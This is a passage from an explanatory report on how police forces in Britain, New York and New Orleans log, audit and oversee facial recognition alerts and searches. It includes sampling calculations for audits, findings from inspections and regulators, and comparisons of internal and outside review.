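None of these systems records everything the four readers need, but together they suggest a minimum. The software should open a record as soon as it sends an alert, and people should add to it at each step.

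1. **Alert.** The software enters an alert number, the time, the camera, the threshold, the software version, the watchlist entry and the name of whoever runs the system.
2. **Comparison.** Each reviewer enters a name, an answer and the features behind it, before seeing anyone else's answer.
3. **Approval.** The supervisor enters a decision and the reason for it, including when the decision is no.
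4. **Action.** Officers enter whether they looked for the person, spoke to him, stopped him or arrested him, how long it took and how they checked his identity.
5. **Result.** An officer enters "correct", "wrong" or "unresolved", with the evidence. "Correct" means only that he was the person on the watchlist, and guilt is a separate question.
6. **Correction.** If the result changes later, someone adds the new one with a date and leaves the old one visible.

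Opening records automatically matters because people sometimes have reasons not to write things down. A detective in Reno testified that she was told not to write a report, but a record that the software had already opened would still have existed.

The rule must also cover systems owned by others. Professional Security's *Data protection watchdog reprimands Met* reports that Metropolitan Police staff used 375 active accounts on Auror, a platform where shops share crime reports and video, although the force had not formally approved the platform. When the Information Commissioner's Office investigated, the force could not produce an audit trail. Similarly, Project NOLA's alerts in New Orleans never appeared in the reports to the council. A force should let officers receive alerts from a system only if it can obtain a complete log from the system's operator.

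Every retrospective search should be recorded, even one that finds nobody. The record should start with the request, and the reviewer should enter an answer for each candidate.

### An invented quarter

Suppose a force's software sends 120 alerts in three months. Reviewers reject 45 after looking at the pictures, and officers act on the other 75. They find the right person 60 times and the wrong person 12 times. In the other three cases, the person disappears before anyone can check their identity.

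| Result | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Rejected on review | 45 |
| Acted on, correct | 60 |
| Acted on, wrong | 12 |
| Acted on, unresolved | 3 |
| **Total** | **120** |

Officers arrest 40 of the 60 people they correctly identified. They also arrest two of the 12 they misidentified and release them after a fingerprint check. If the force reports only arrests, its total of 42 will leave out ten of the 12 misidentifications and count the other two as successes.

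The full table shows errors that the figure of 42 arrests leaves out. Of the 72 people whom officers identified, 12 were the wrong person, or one in six. Officers did not identify three others, so between 16 and 20 per cent of the alerts they acted on were wrong. If every rejection was right, the software sent at least 57 false alerts and the reviewers caught 45 of them, or at most 79 per cent. A chief who sees these figures knows that the software needs a higher threshold or the reviewers need more help.

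The total of 120 alerts must come from the software's log. If the force instead adds up officers' completed records, any alert that nobody recorded will be missing from both the total and the breakdown, so the table will always balance. If the software sent 120 alerts and officers completed 113 records, the report should show the other seven as "no record", and a supervisor should find out what happened to them.

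The next report should revise this one. Suppose officers later establish that one of the three missing people was correctly identified and two were not, and a court finds that one of the 40 arrests counted as correct was of the wrong man. The quarter then has 60 correct alerts, 15 wrong ones and none unresolved, and the total is still 120. Without such revisions, the statistics would never include the mistakes that take longest to discover, including most of the wrongful arrests that put people in jail for months.

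Another line should give the number of alerts that officers acted on after a reviewer had rejected them, as police did at Kenwood High School. This number should be zero, and if it isn't, the force has a problem that the other totals would not show.

### Workload

Keeping these records would add little work to live facial recognition deployments in London, though officers may object that they already spend too much time on paperwork. The 200 alerts in January come to fewer than ten per deployment, and deployments usually last several hours. At three minutes per record, the team would spend about half an hour in total on each deployment's records.

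Retrospective searches are more numerous. Spending two minutes on each of the NYPD's roughly 26,000 analyses in 2025 would take about 870 hours, or half of one person's working year. That is a real but small amount of extra work for a department that already has to count its requests, matches and failed searches for the annual audit.

Project NOLA's system would be harder to manage because its cameras repeatedly flag the same person. If officers had to fill in a form for each hit, they would soon stop reading the forms. The software could instead group repeated alerts for the same watchlist entry until a reviewer makes a decision, and record the number of hits. The grouping should stop as soon as a reviewer rejects a match, because the next face may belong to someone else.

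British forces seem to accept that better records are feasible. Biometric Update reports that the five forces audited by the Information Commissioner's Office accepted 93 of its 107 recommendations in full and the rest in part. The recommendations included keeping comprehensive logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition* adds that the regulator wants records of what personal information police use, where it comes from and who receives it.

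### Secrecy of investigations

Police also worry that publishing records could warn suspects or reveal how an investigation works. At the council's February 2025 hearing, Michael Gerber said the NYPD was open to publishing more data and was discussing an audit that would increase transparency without impeding police work, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's stance on Intro 233 regarding facial recognition technology* (2025).

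Publishing a single record could tip off a suspect, because it might show that police are looking for a particular man near a particular station. Quarterly totals carry much less risk. Knowing that officers stopped 12 people by mistake last spring would not tell a suspect whether he is on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police publish the place, the threshold and the length of the watchlist for every deployment, and still made more than a hundred arrests with live facial recognition in January.

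If a total is small enough to reveal an operation, such as a single alert in a terrorism case, the force can delay it or combine it with other categories, but somebody outside the force should still see the full figure. New York uses this approach for the names of surveillance products. Police may withhold a name from the public if publishing it would endanger someone or interfere with an active investigation, but they must publish an explanation and cannot withhold the name from the city's commissioner of investigation. The commissioner may state publicly that the police had no good reason to withhold it.

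Without such an arrangement, the dispute can end up in court. Amnesty International says the NYPD used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019, and the department kept the details confidential. In February 2025, at least five years after those cases, an appeals court ordered the NYPD to disclose documents about the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

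### The privacy of people wrongly flagged

If a force keeps the faces, names and locations of people flagged by false alerts, a mistake that lasted five minutes can leave an innocent person in a police database for years. Deleting these records immediately would avoid this, but it would also destroy the evidence that the person needs for a complaint and that an auditor needs to repeat the comparison.

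The force can keep the statistical information, such as the time, result and length of the stop, without a name. The pictures and any name should go into a locked file that officers cannot search or use for watchlists. Three months might be long enough to keep the file for most complaints, and a complaint or court case would extend that period. The software needs to enforce the deletion date automatically. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the Met relied on a review before manual deletion, so a missed review could leave a picture in the system for too long. The regulator could not confirm that investigators were following the retention rules for the pictures they searched with.

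Published reports can also identify people when the numbers are small. If a town has one false alert in a quarter and the report gives the person's age, race and street, neighbours may be able to work out who it was. The force can publish the total every quarter and the breakdown by race once a year, when there are more cases. The elected body's reviewers can see the details in confidence.

Officers should give anyone they stop and release a slip with the alert number, the reason for the stop and the deadline for requesting the record, because that person will not receive court papers. Without the slip, the person may never learn that a camera was involved, and so may not know to complain before the record is deleted.

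## Internal police audits

Internal auditors usually read a sample of the force's records to check whether officers followed the rules. Many forces in England and Wales do not carry out the audits that national rules require, or cannot show that they did. Even a careful audit can miss common breaches if the sample is too small, and it will miss unlogged alerts unless the auditor looks beyond the log.

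### From the full list to a correction

The auditor first needs a list of every record the rules cover in a given period, such as all alerts from the past three months. The auditor should then use a random number generator to choose which records to check, because a unit that chooses its own files will probably send the tidiest ones. Giving the unit short notice also helps, because it leaves little time to fill in missing approvals.

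The auditor then compares each record with the written rules. This is easier if each rule is written as a yes-or-no question. Two auditors may disagree about whether a supervisor reviewed a match "properly", but they will usually agree about whether she signed before officers made the stop. A computer can check times and empty fields in every record, so people need to sample records only for questions that require judgement, such as whether the evidence against a suspect came from a source other than the match.

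A complete file can still contain a wrong match. To look for such errors, the auditor can send the original pictures for another independent check, mixed with pairs that the auditor already knows to be matches or non-matches.

When a record fails an audit, the auditor has to find out why. Suppose four of 59 records lack a supervisor's approval. If one sergeant handled all four, she may need training or discipline. If all four come from night shifts with no lieutenant on duty, training will not help, and the force has to change the rota or let someone else approve these actions. The auditor must also follow up the four cases. If any led to an arrest, the prosecutor and the defence need to know that no supervisor approved the action.

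Auditors should test corrections again after a few months, because they can be reversed. In November 2024, chief constables learned of a higher threshold for facial searches of the Police National Database, a shared store of British police records, intended to reduce the software's demographic bias. The change reduced false matches but also correct ones. Biometric Update reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, lowered the threshold again later that month after feedback from police. An auditor who checked the setting only right after the first change would have missed the reversal.

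### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of all records break the rules and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of missing every breach = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records involve a breach, a sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of including no breaches (0.95²⁰). The auditor needs to sample 59 records to cut that chance to about 5 per cent.

| Share of records that break the rules | Chance that 20 records miss every breach | Chance that 59 records miss every breach | Records needed to cut the chance to about 5% |
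|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 299 |

The required sample size hardly depends on how many records the force has, unless the total is small. For 200 records containing ten breaches, a sample of 51 would be enough instead of 59.

By the same formula, an auditor who finds no breaches in a sample of *n* records can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A chief who announces that an audit of 20 files found no problems has therefore shown only that the breach rate is probably below about 15 per cent.

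Measuring the breach rate takes a larger sample than detecting a breach. If three of 59 records break the rules, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 14 per cent. Estimating a rate of 5 per cent to within two percentage points takes about 460 records. A force that wants to know whether its breach rate has fallen since last year therefore needs hundreds of records from each year.

Random samples also contain few of the cases that matter most. If officers claim an emergency in 1 per cent of alerts, a sample of 59 alerts has a 55 per cent chance of including none of these claims. The auditor should read every emergency claim, every complaint and every arrest that followed an alert, and sample the rest. The auditor should report the two groups separately, because the hand-picked cases would distort the overall rate.

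A single dishonest officer is even harder to find by random sampling. If the New York officer who placed alerts on people for immigration authorities had made one in 200 of his department's entries, a random sample of 59 entries would have had a 74 per cent chance of missing all of his. Counting entries by officer and by stated reason would have given the auditor a better chance of finding him, because the officer's totals might have stood out.

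### Alerts that nobody logged

These calculations are reliable only if the log includes every alert. An auditor in New Orleans could have read all 19 requests logged by 2023 without learning that officers were receiving alerts from Project NOLA. To find missing alerts, an auditor has to compare the log with records that someone else made, or that officers made for another purpose.

| Other record | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
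|---|---|---|
| The vendor's server records | Every alert the software sent | Alerts from systems that the force does not know its officers use |
| Officers' accounts on alert apps | Who can receive alerts, including from unapproved systems | Whether an officer read an alert or acted on it |
| Arrest reports | Alerts that led to an arrest | Stops without an arrest, and arrests where the officer left out the alert |

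Officers in New Orleans rarely mentioned the alerts in their reports, so the account list would probably have been the most useful record. The department would have had to get it from Project NOLA, or it could have inspected work phones for the app instead.

If a vendor will not share its server records, the auditor can still estimate how many alerts are missing from the log. Say the log contains 90 alerts, and the auditor finds 20 in arrest reports and body-camera video, 15 of which are also in the log. The log contains three-quarters of the alerts found in those other records, so the total is probably about 120 (90 ÷ 0.75). This method assumes that officers are as likely to log the alerts in arrest reports as any others. They probably log alerts that lead to arrests more reliably than alerts that come to nothing, which would make 120 an underestimate.

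Some faults leave no trace in the log or the server records. Computer Weekly describes a Scottish review that found facial searches could not use "a sizeable portion" of custody photographs. Police Scotland blamed a software problem that saved the pictures below the recommended minimum size. A search for one of those people would return no match, and its record would look normal. An auditor would find the fault only by testing the database, for instance by searching for people whose photographs should be in it.

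### What insiders do well and badly

Internal auditors can open case files and question officers without negotiating for access. They may know about practices that an outsider wouldn't find in any document, such as detectives on one squad sharing a login. They can also work quickly. An auditor who finds a cleared suspect on a watchlist can have the entry removed before the next deployment, whereas New York's inspector general reported in November 2026 on searches from 2024 and 2025. A chief can also impose discipline that the inspector general can only recommend.

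Internal auditors check the work of colleagues and may depend on a commander for their next posting. If the true breach rate is 5 per cent, an auditor who gives colleagues the benefit of the doubt in half of all breaches will record a rate of 2.5 per cent on average. The chance that 59 records produce no recorded breaches then rises from 5 to 22 per cent, even if nobody hides anything.

Internal auditors also tend to check only what the force's own policy requires. If peer review is optional, as in the New Orleans draft, an auditor who finds that no peer review took place has no breach to report. The chief decides who sees the audit results, and New Orleans appears never to have published its promised review of the Project NOLA alerts.

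A force can reduce these weaknesses by having the auditor report to someone outside the unit, preferably a police board as well as the chief, and by letting an outsider recheck a few of the same files. The recheck shows how many breaches the first auditor excused and gives that auditor a reason to be strict.

Internal police audits are at an early stage in Britain. According to Biometric Update, the data protection regulator recommended that all forces develop internal audit procedures, and said in its summary that the Metropolitan Police's data protection officer seemed "detached" from the oversight of retrospective searches.

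### The 2026 inspection in England and Wales

In November 2025 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine retrospective facial recognition. One purpose was to find out whether the software's demographic bias had affected anyone, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police: Biometrics*. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces: British Transport Police, the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. They published a 58-page report in November 2026.

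Inspectors visited seven forces, which is too few to estimate national error rates reliably, but the visits let them see how differently forces work. The UK total is more than 300,000 search requests a year. In the year to March 2026, two forces each made over 25,000 requests, while several made fewer than 1,000.

Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to confirm a possible match through other enquiries. Some less experienced ones did not know that the result was intelligence rather than evidence, and in a small number of cases officers' reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update, which makes it more important for supervisors to check their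 work.

Inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They would have needed to know which arrests followed a search, which of those matches were wrong and who the arrested people were. Their uncertainty offers little reassurance, because forces often could not tell even how much the searches helped, and many wrongful arrests could have gone unnoticed in their records.

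Big Brother Watch says the report found that police "aren't even logging" their use of the technology and that people could become suspects with no documented reason. Other accounts of the report make the less sweeping claim that record-keeping is inconsistent. Inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's software for managing and analysing searches, but better records there would not help an innocent person whose search went unrecorded elsewhere.

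HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* groups the report's 16 recommendations under governance, national standards, consistent use, supervision, and guidance and training. By 30 June 2027, every force should have a policy and officials should review the audit requirements. By the end of 2027, the police chiefs' council should decide what information forces must collect about their searches, and the government should set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition. It would make more sense to decide what information forces must collect before reviewing the audit requirements, because otherwise officials may write audit rules in June for records that forces have to redesign by December.

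### Two forces audited exactly the right number

National rules require forces to audit 1 per cent of their retrospective facial recognition records. The inspectors cited figures from the police chiefs' council on how many did so, which LBC reported:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
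| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |
| **Total** | **43** |

Twelve forces met the minimum, counting the ten that checked extra records, which was hardly a fault. Nine had no auditor who could do the work. The remaining 22 may have carried out good audits and neglected the paperwork, but nobody at national level could tell whether they had. The groups add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales given in the Home Office's summary of its Cognitec evaluation, so each force apparently belongs to only one group.

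These figures show how much the forces checked but not what they found, so a force that audited the required number of files could have found dozens of breaches or none.

The 1 per cent rule itself is also poor, because it gives smaller forces too few records to detect breaches reliably. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) gives the number of facial searches that several forces ran on the Police National Database in 2023–24. The Metropolitan Police ran 31,078, so its auditor would check 311 records and almost certainly find a breach if one record in 20 contained one. At the same breach rate, an auditor in Greater Manchester, which ran 5,290 searches, would check 53 records and have a 7 per cent chance of missing every breach. In South Wales, which ran 1,727, the auditor would check 17 records and the chance of missing every breach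 would be 42 per cent. For a force with 900 searches, the auditor would check nine and that chance would rise to 63 per cent.

Requiring every force to check at least 59 records would fix this without more work overall. If each of the 43 forces checked 59, the total would be 2,537 records, compared with 3,000 for a 1 per cent sample of 300,000 searches. The largest forces should still check more than 59, since a fault in 1 per cent of their searches affects hundreds of people.

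### The Home Office survey

Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of people who use the Police National Database. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third thought it did or were unsure.

A check of files could not have revealed this, because a file may contain the right signatures and a note of further enquiries even if the officer does not know why the enquiries were necessary.

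The survey's weakness is its low response rate, as only 779 of the roughly 6,000 people eligible (13 per cent) answered. If the Home Office had picked 779 users at random and all of them had replied, its estimates would have been accurate to about three percentage points. That margin doesn't apply here because people chose whether to answer. The share of all users who are wrong or unsure about the rule could be anywhere from about 4 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply knows it, to 91 per cent, if none of them does. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can establish little about the 87 per cent who didn't reply.

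The error could go in either direction. Officers who care about facial recognition may have been more willing to answer and better informed, while officers with a grievance about their training may have wanted to report it. The survey also covered database users, for whom most existing training was designed. Detectives who only receive the results may know less. A force could get a more reliable answer by asking every officer who requests a search two or three questions before the search runs.

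### New Orleans' audit and purge clauses

The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy assigns audits to the Professional Standards and Accountability Bureau, an internal unit, and gives it access to every document about a facial recognition request. Officers would have to provide a reason, an incident report and a type of offence for each search. If they searched on someone else's behalf, they would also have to give that person's name and job title.

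An auditor could check these items quickly, but a search could pass even if nobody had compared the faces carefully or looked for other evidence. The draft does not set a sample size or require the bureau to look for unlogged alerts, publish its audit results or send them to the City Council. Another clause makes the standards bureau responsible for ensuring that the department collects data on its searches, so auditors who found the data incomplete would have to report their own bureau's failure.

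Under the most troublesome clause, all request files "shall be audited and purged on an annual basis". Read literally, this requires an audit of every file, which is much stricter than the British 1 per cent and feasible for a department with 19 requests. But the department could audit a file and destroy it the same day, and then nobody could check the audit.

A deputy chief would set the timetable for destroying files. That officer's bureau includes the intelligence unit, which handles some of the department's information requests, so the person deciding when to destroy evidence would have an interest in the result. The draft protects files for ongoing investigations until the investigation ends "and/or" court proceedings are final. Staff could argue that this wording lets them destroy a file once detectives finish, even if the defendant is still awaiting trial.

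The standards bureau would keep a record of each purge for at least seven years, which could prove that a file once existed. The draft does not specify what the record must contain, so it might not show who approved the search or whether the match was correct.

Mistakes often take more than a year to surface. Even if New Orleans officers had made a file for every Project NOLA alert, an annual purge could have removed the first year's files long before the police chief stopped the alerts in April 2025.

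Annual purging also prevents auditors from combining files from several years, which small departments need to do. If 5 per cent of files break the rules and a department has 19 files a year, there is a 38 per cent chance that a year's files contain no breach. Over four years and 76 files, the chance drops to 2 per cent. The department's statistical log might survive the purge, but an auditor could not use it to compare the pictures again.

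### Deleting personal data while keeping an audit possible

Keeping every file would preserve the evidence but expose innocent people to misuse of their data or hacking. A force can reduce that risk by keeping only a small random sample of full files, plus any file that involves an arrest or a complaint. With 2,000 files a year, for example, the auditor could choose 60 at random before staff delete the rest on schedule. The auditor could lock the retained files away for several years and should hold the only key.

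Besides the anonymous statistics and the approver's name, the force can keep a hash of each deleted file. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel of a picture produces a different code. If a defence lawyer later presents a copy of a deleted file, the auditor can calculate its hash and check whether it matches the stored one. This works only if a copy still exists, so the force still needs the locked sample.

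Police have also often kept pictures they should have deleted. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, says he found "a culture of non-deletion" on his visits to forces. He writes that 170 months have passed since a High Court judge gave the Metropolitan Police "months rather than years" to revise their policy on keeping custody photographs. In 2026, HMICFRS again found custody photographs that police should have deleted.

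An auditor who reads only search files will not notice photographs that the police should have deleted. The check has to start from a list of people whose photographs should be gone, such as those released without charge whose retention period has ended. The auditor picks 59 of them at random and looks for each one in the database. If none is there, the force can be reasonably confident that it has wrongly kept photographs of fewer than 5 per cent of the people on the list.

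## Outside review and how its findings compare with internal audits

In the first half of 2025, supervisors in the New York Police Department judged 99 per cent of street stops lawful. A court-appointed monitor reviewed the same stops and found 89 per cent lawful. The department's internal audit unit, whose work her team had helped improve, came much closer to her figure. Outside reviewers also miss things, and most can only recommend changes.

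### What each reviewer can demand and order

| Reviewer | Who appoints them | What records they can demand | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The police chief | Any file the force holds | Nothing directly, but the chief can order corrections and discipline |
| Inspector general (New York) | The city's commissioner of investigation | Police records, with a published count of refusals | Nothing, only recommendations |
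| Data regulator (UK) | The Crown, on ministers' advice | In a consensual audit, whatever the force has agreed to show; in an investigation, any relevant information | Changes to how a force handles personal data |
| Inspectorate (England and Wales) | The Crown, on ministers' advice | Information needed for an inspection | Nothing, only recommendations |
| Court-appointed monitor (New York) | A federal judge | Records covered by the court's orders, such as stop reports | Nothing directly, but the judge can enforce the orders |
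| Civilian board | Usually a mayor, a council or voters | Depends on local law | Depends on local law, from approving policies to giving advice |
| Court | Depends on the country and the court | Evidence relevant to the case in front of it | An end to an unlawful practice, or compensation |

Some of these reviewers are more independent than others. New York's mayor appoints both the police commissioner and the commissioner of investigation, who oversees the inspector general. A federal judge answers to neither commissioner.

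A board with strong formal powers may never use them if nobody tells its members what to ask for. The Milwaukee commissioner who learned at a public meeting that searches were continuing had no regular report on them. Sampson argues that police boards should treat biometric data as they treat money, and know how much the force holds, where it came from and who is using it. The UK data regulator expected facial recognition to be a standing item on the relevant boards' agendas, but only some boards had made it one.

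### Four verdicts on New York's street stops

The closest direct comparison between internal and outside review concerns street stops, not AI. In 2013 a federal court ordered the NYPD to bring its stops, frisks and searches into line with the Constitution and appointed a monitor to check that it did. The current monitor is Mylan Denerstein, a lawyer in private practice.

The outside review team reads a sample of 100 stop reports a month and decides whether each stop, and any frisk (a pat-down for weapons) or search, had a sufficient legal basis. For the last quarter of 2025, the team added 105 reports from a specialised unit and from public housing, for a total of 405. The police make three checks of their own. An officer's immediate supervisor reviews each report, and local commanders inspect their own units. The Quality Assurance Section, the internal audit unit, samples reports from every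 command in the city and read 2,098 in the same quarter.

The figures below come from Denerstein's *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026) and *Monitor’s Thirty-Second Report* (2026). Each cell gives the share the reviewer judged unlawful.

| Reviewer | Stops, first half of 2025 | Frisks | Searches | Stops, last quarter of 2025 | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate supervisors | 1% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
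| Local commanders | 8% | 12% | 14% | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Internal audit unit | 8% | 19% | 18% | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Monitor | 11% | 27% | 27% | 9% | 24% | 25% |

If the monitor's verdicts are right, supervisors in the first half of the year recognised at most one in eleven unlawful stops and at most about one in five unlawful frisks and searches. These are upper limits because they assume that the monitor also rejected every stop that a supervisor rejected.

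Denerstein writes that the internal audit unit's results now generally match hers. This is fair for stops but generous for frisks. In the last quarter, she judged 24 per cent of frisks unlawful, while the audit unit judged only 11 per cent unlawful. Her team examined 199 stops that included a frisk, so sampling error alone could plausibly move her figure to between 18 and 30 per cent, which is still well above the audit unit's. The 55 extra reports from the specialised unit may explain some of the difference, because such units have a worse record on frisks than other officers.

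The monitor's verdict is also an opinion, though arrest rates give it some support. Of the stops she judged lawful, 38 per cent ended in an arrest, compared with 5 per cent of those she judged unlawful. Officers with good grounds for a stop should find more offenders, so a gap is to be expected if her team can tell good grounds from bad. But reports of stops that end in an arrest may also be more detailed, and a reviewer who knows that the officer found a gun may think better of the reasons for the stop.

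Stops based on watchlist alerts might have a better record than the average street stop. In late 2025 the New York monitor judged 95 per cent of stops lawful when they followed an emergency or city helpline call, and 83 per cent when officers acted on their own observations. An alert is like a call because someone other than the officer supplies the reason for the stop. Whether an alert was right is also easier to check, since a fingerprint can establish a person's identity but not whether a stop was lawful. The New York percentages therefore cannot be applied to facial recognition. Review by the immediate supervisor is probably also weak for alerts, because a sergeant reads an officer's account of an alert in much the same position as an account of a stop.

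### How the internal auditors improved, and what they left out

When the Quality Assurance Section began judging stops, it found far fewer violations than the monitor did. Denerstein's team worked with the department on audit quality, and the two sets of results moved closer together. Nobody ran a controlled test, so other changes in the department may have helped. Still, the change is good evidence that internal auditors can become stricter when someone outside the force examines the same kind of record.

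The improvement did not reach every unit. The NYPD violated court orders by failing to audit stops by its Community Response Team, a specialised patrol unit, between 2023 and March 2026, according to Amsterdam News (2026). A federal monitor was overseeing the department throughout that period. The team particularly needed auditing, since the monitor found that 83 per cent of stops by specialised units in 2025 were lawful, compared with 94 per cent for patrol officers and other non-specialised units. About 91 per cent of the people whom the specialised teams stopped, frisked or searched were black or Hispanic, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*.

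Officers also leave some stops unreported. In the last quarter of 2025, the monitor's team identified 38 stops in a separate audit and found no stop report for seven of them, or 18 per cent. With so few stops, the true share could be from about 8 to 34 per cent. These figures exclude stops where the officer left the body camera off, because the team cannot reliably count them.

### The UK data regulator's audits

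The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, has audited how British police handle personal data when they use facial recognition. Its first five audits covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales together with Gwent. The regulator refers to five forces, apparently counting the last two as one. Its auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the software. The forces accepted 93 of the auditors' 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part.

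Compliance was generally better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. Biometric Update reported that Greater Manchester Police received a "reasonable" rating for live use but only a "limited" one for retrospective use, because the force had no policy for searching the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what. One likely reason is that a live deployment is a planned public event with a named commander, while many investigators can request retrospective searches from their desks.

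The Metropolitan Police audit, published in November 2026, had a similar result. The regulator made 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective use. All three urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches, as did another 11 marked high priority. Staff said they searched the national database only after the force's own system found no match, but the force had not properly documented this process. Biometric Update reports that, for live use, the force did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it.

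Both kinds of use at the Met were still rated "reasonable", which means that procedures to support data protection were in place but needed improvement. The rating does not measure accuracy. The published description of the earlier audits does not suggest that the auditors compared any faces again, so a force could receive a good rating while its reviewers were accepting many false matches.

The first five audits were also consensual. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* says that both forces agreed to theirs, and Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* adds that the regulator settled the scope with them beforehand. Cooperation makes it easier to interview staff and see the software in use, but a force with something to hide could refuse an audit or agree to a scope that excluded the problem. There is no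 sign that any of these forces did so.

### What insiders reported about Auror

The regulator has stronger powers when it investigates a suspected breach. In September 2026 it issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice to the Metropolitan Police over Auror, the retail crime platform that staff had used without formal approval. The ICO said staff uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18, between January and September 2024.

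People inside the force had noticed problems at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* describes two internal security reports. One was about an officer who had recognised suspects in a shop's footage and uploaded their full names. The other was about officers collecting footage through Auror, although the force's cybersecurity team had not approved it.

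The force suspended the platform in September 2024 and brought it back in January 2026 with a contract, training and a data protection assessment. The enforcement notice came two years after the suspension, too late to stop the original uploads. But the regulator found that the force was still failing to ensure that staff used only approved outside technology, and ordered it to review its controls, test them regularly and report on its progress. New Orleans police had a similar problem with Project NOLA, but no outside body with a comparable power intervened.

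### The federal audit that missed Project NOLA

Federal auditors examined how facial recognition was used in New Orleans in 2023, the year Project NOLA's alerts began reaching officers' phones. They reviewed 19 requests for retrospective searches and found that only one had produced a match that helped investigators. They did not mention Project NOLA, according to ASIS International, whose article doesn't identify the auditing body.

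The auditors seem to have reviewed the official process correctly but missed the one that officers were using more. Several investigators told the auditors that they were reluctant to make more requests because results were slow and rarely included a match. The auditors could then have asked what those investigators were using instead.

An insider and a newspaper brought the alerts to light. The Washington Post began requesting public records about them in February 2025. By its account, Superintendent Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April after a police captain recognised that they could be a problem. The pause first covered only the district that includes the French Quarter, and she extended it citywide a few weeks later. The captain may have acted because of the newspaper's questions, but could see what officers were doing, which the federal auditors apparently could not.

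### What happens after a finding

New York's inspector general has made 275 recommendations to the police since 2015, not counting some from late 2025. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General* (2026) gives their status:

- 159 fully implemented (58 per cent)
- 27 partially implemented
- 26 accepted in principle
- 7 under consideration
- 47 rejected (17 per cent)
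- 9 no longer applicable.

The department's acting commissioner combines the first three groups and says that the police have implemented or accepted more than 75 per cent of the recommendations. That figure includes those "accepted in principle", which means that the police agree with the aim but have not yet acted. The police have carried out 68 per cent at least in part. Progress can also be slow. The 21 recommendations that the police completed during the latest review period include at least one from a 2015 report.

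A simple count of implemented recommendations gives one about social media training the same weight as one that could prevent wrongful arrests, so a force could implement most recommendations and still reject the most important ones. Rejection also isn't always final. In 2025, the City Council put some of the inspector general's rejected proposals into law.

The recommendations on the NYPD's gang database are the most relevant to watchlists. In October 2025, the inspector general found that the police needed to explain what evidence justified adding someone to the database and to define more clearly how they renewed and removed entries. The police accepted all 13 new recommendations, including one to carry out internal reviews and audits every quarter.

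Internal findings often lead to little. In the first half of 2025, the NYPD's audit unit identified 305 unlawful stops and reported them to the officers' commanders. Denerstein lists what the commanders did:

- gave the officer instructions in 150 cases
- took no action in 97
- rejected the finding in 29
- put a negative note on the officer's record in 21
- imposed formal discipline in 8.

The previous period, the year to September 2024, was worse. According to Denerstein (2025), *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor*, the unit read about 44 per cent of all stop reports that year, far more than the 1 per cent that British forces must audit. The unit found 4,458 unlawful stops, frisks and searches, though one encounter could count more than once. Eight led to formal discipline and 110 to a negative note. In one Bronx precinct, commanders sent the same officer for instruction or training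 14 times in twelve months, and told one sergeant 21 times that he or she had missed an unlawful action.

Results in southern Brooklyn suggest that stronger consequences might improve compliance. Senior NYPD officials summoned the area's commanders to three meetings between December 2024 and March 2025 to explain their units' failures, which included unreported stops. After the first two meetings, most officers at fault received only instruction or retraining. Before the third, commanders disciplined or moved officers who had repeatedly broken the rules, and disbanded one team. The department's next review found missing stop reports or search consent forms in only 1 per cent of the encounters it examined.

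The commanders knew this review was coming, and it covered only four weeks. By January 2026 they were meeting for a fourth time because units had again stopped disciplining repeat offenders. The improvement seems to have depended on continued pressure from their superiors.

### What UK courts have decided

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, the court found that this use breached privacy rights because there were too few limits on where officers could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. The ruling did not ban the technology, and forces continued to use it under revised rules.

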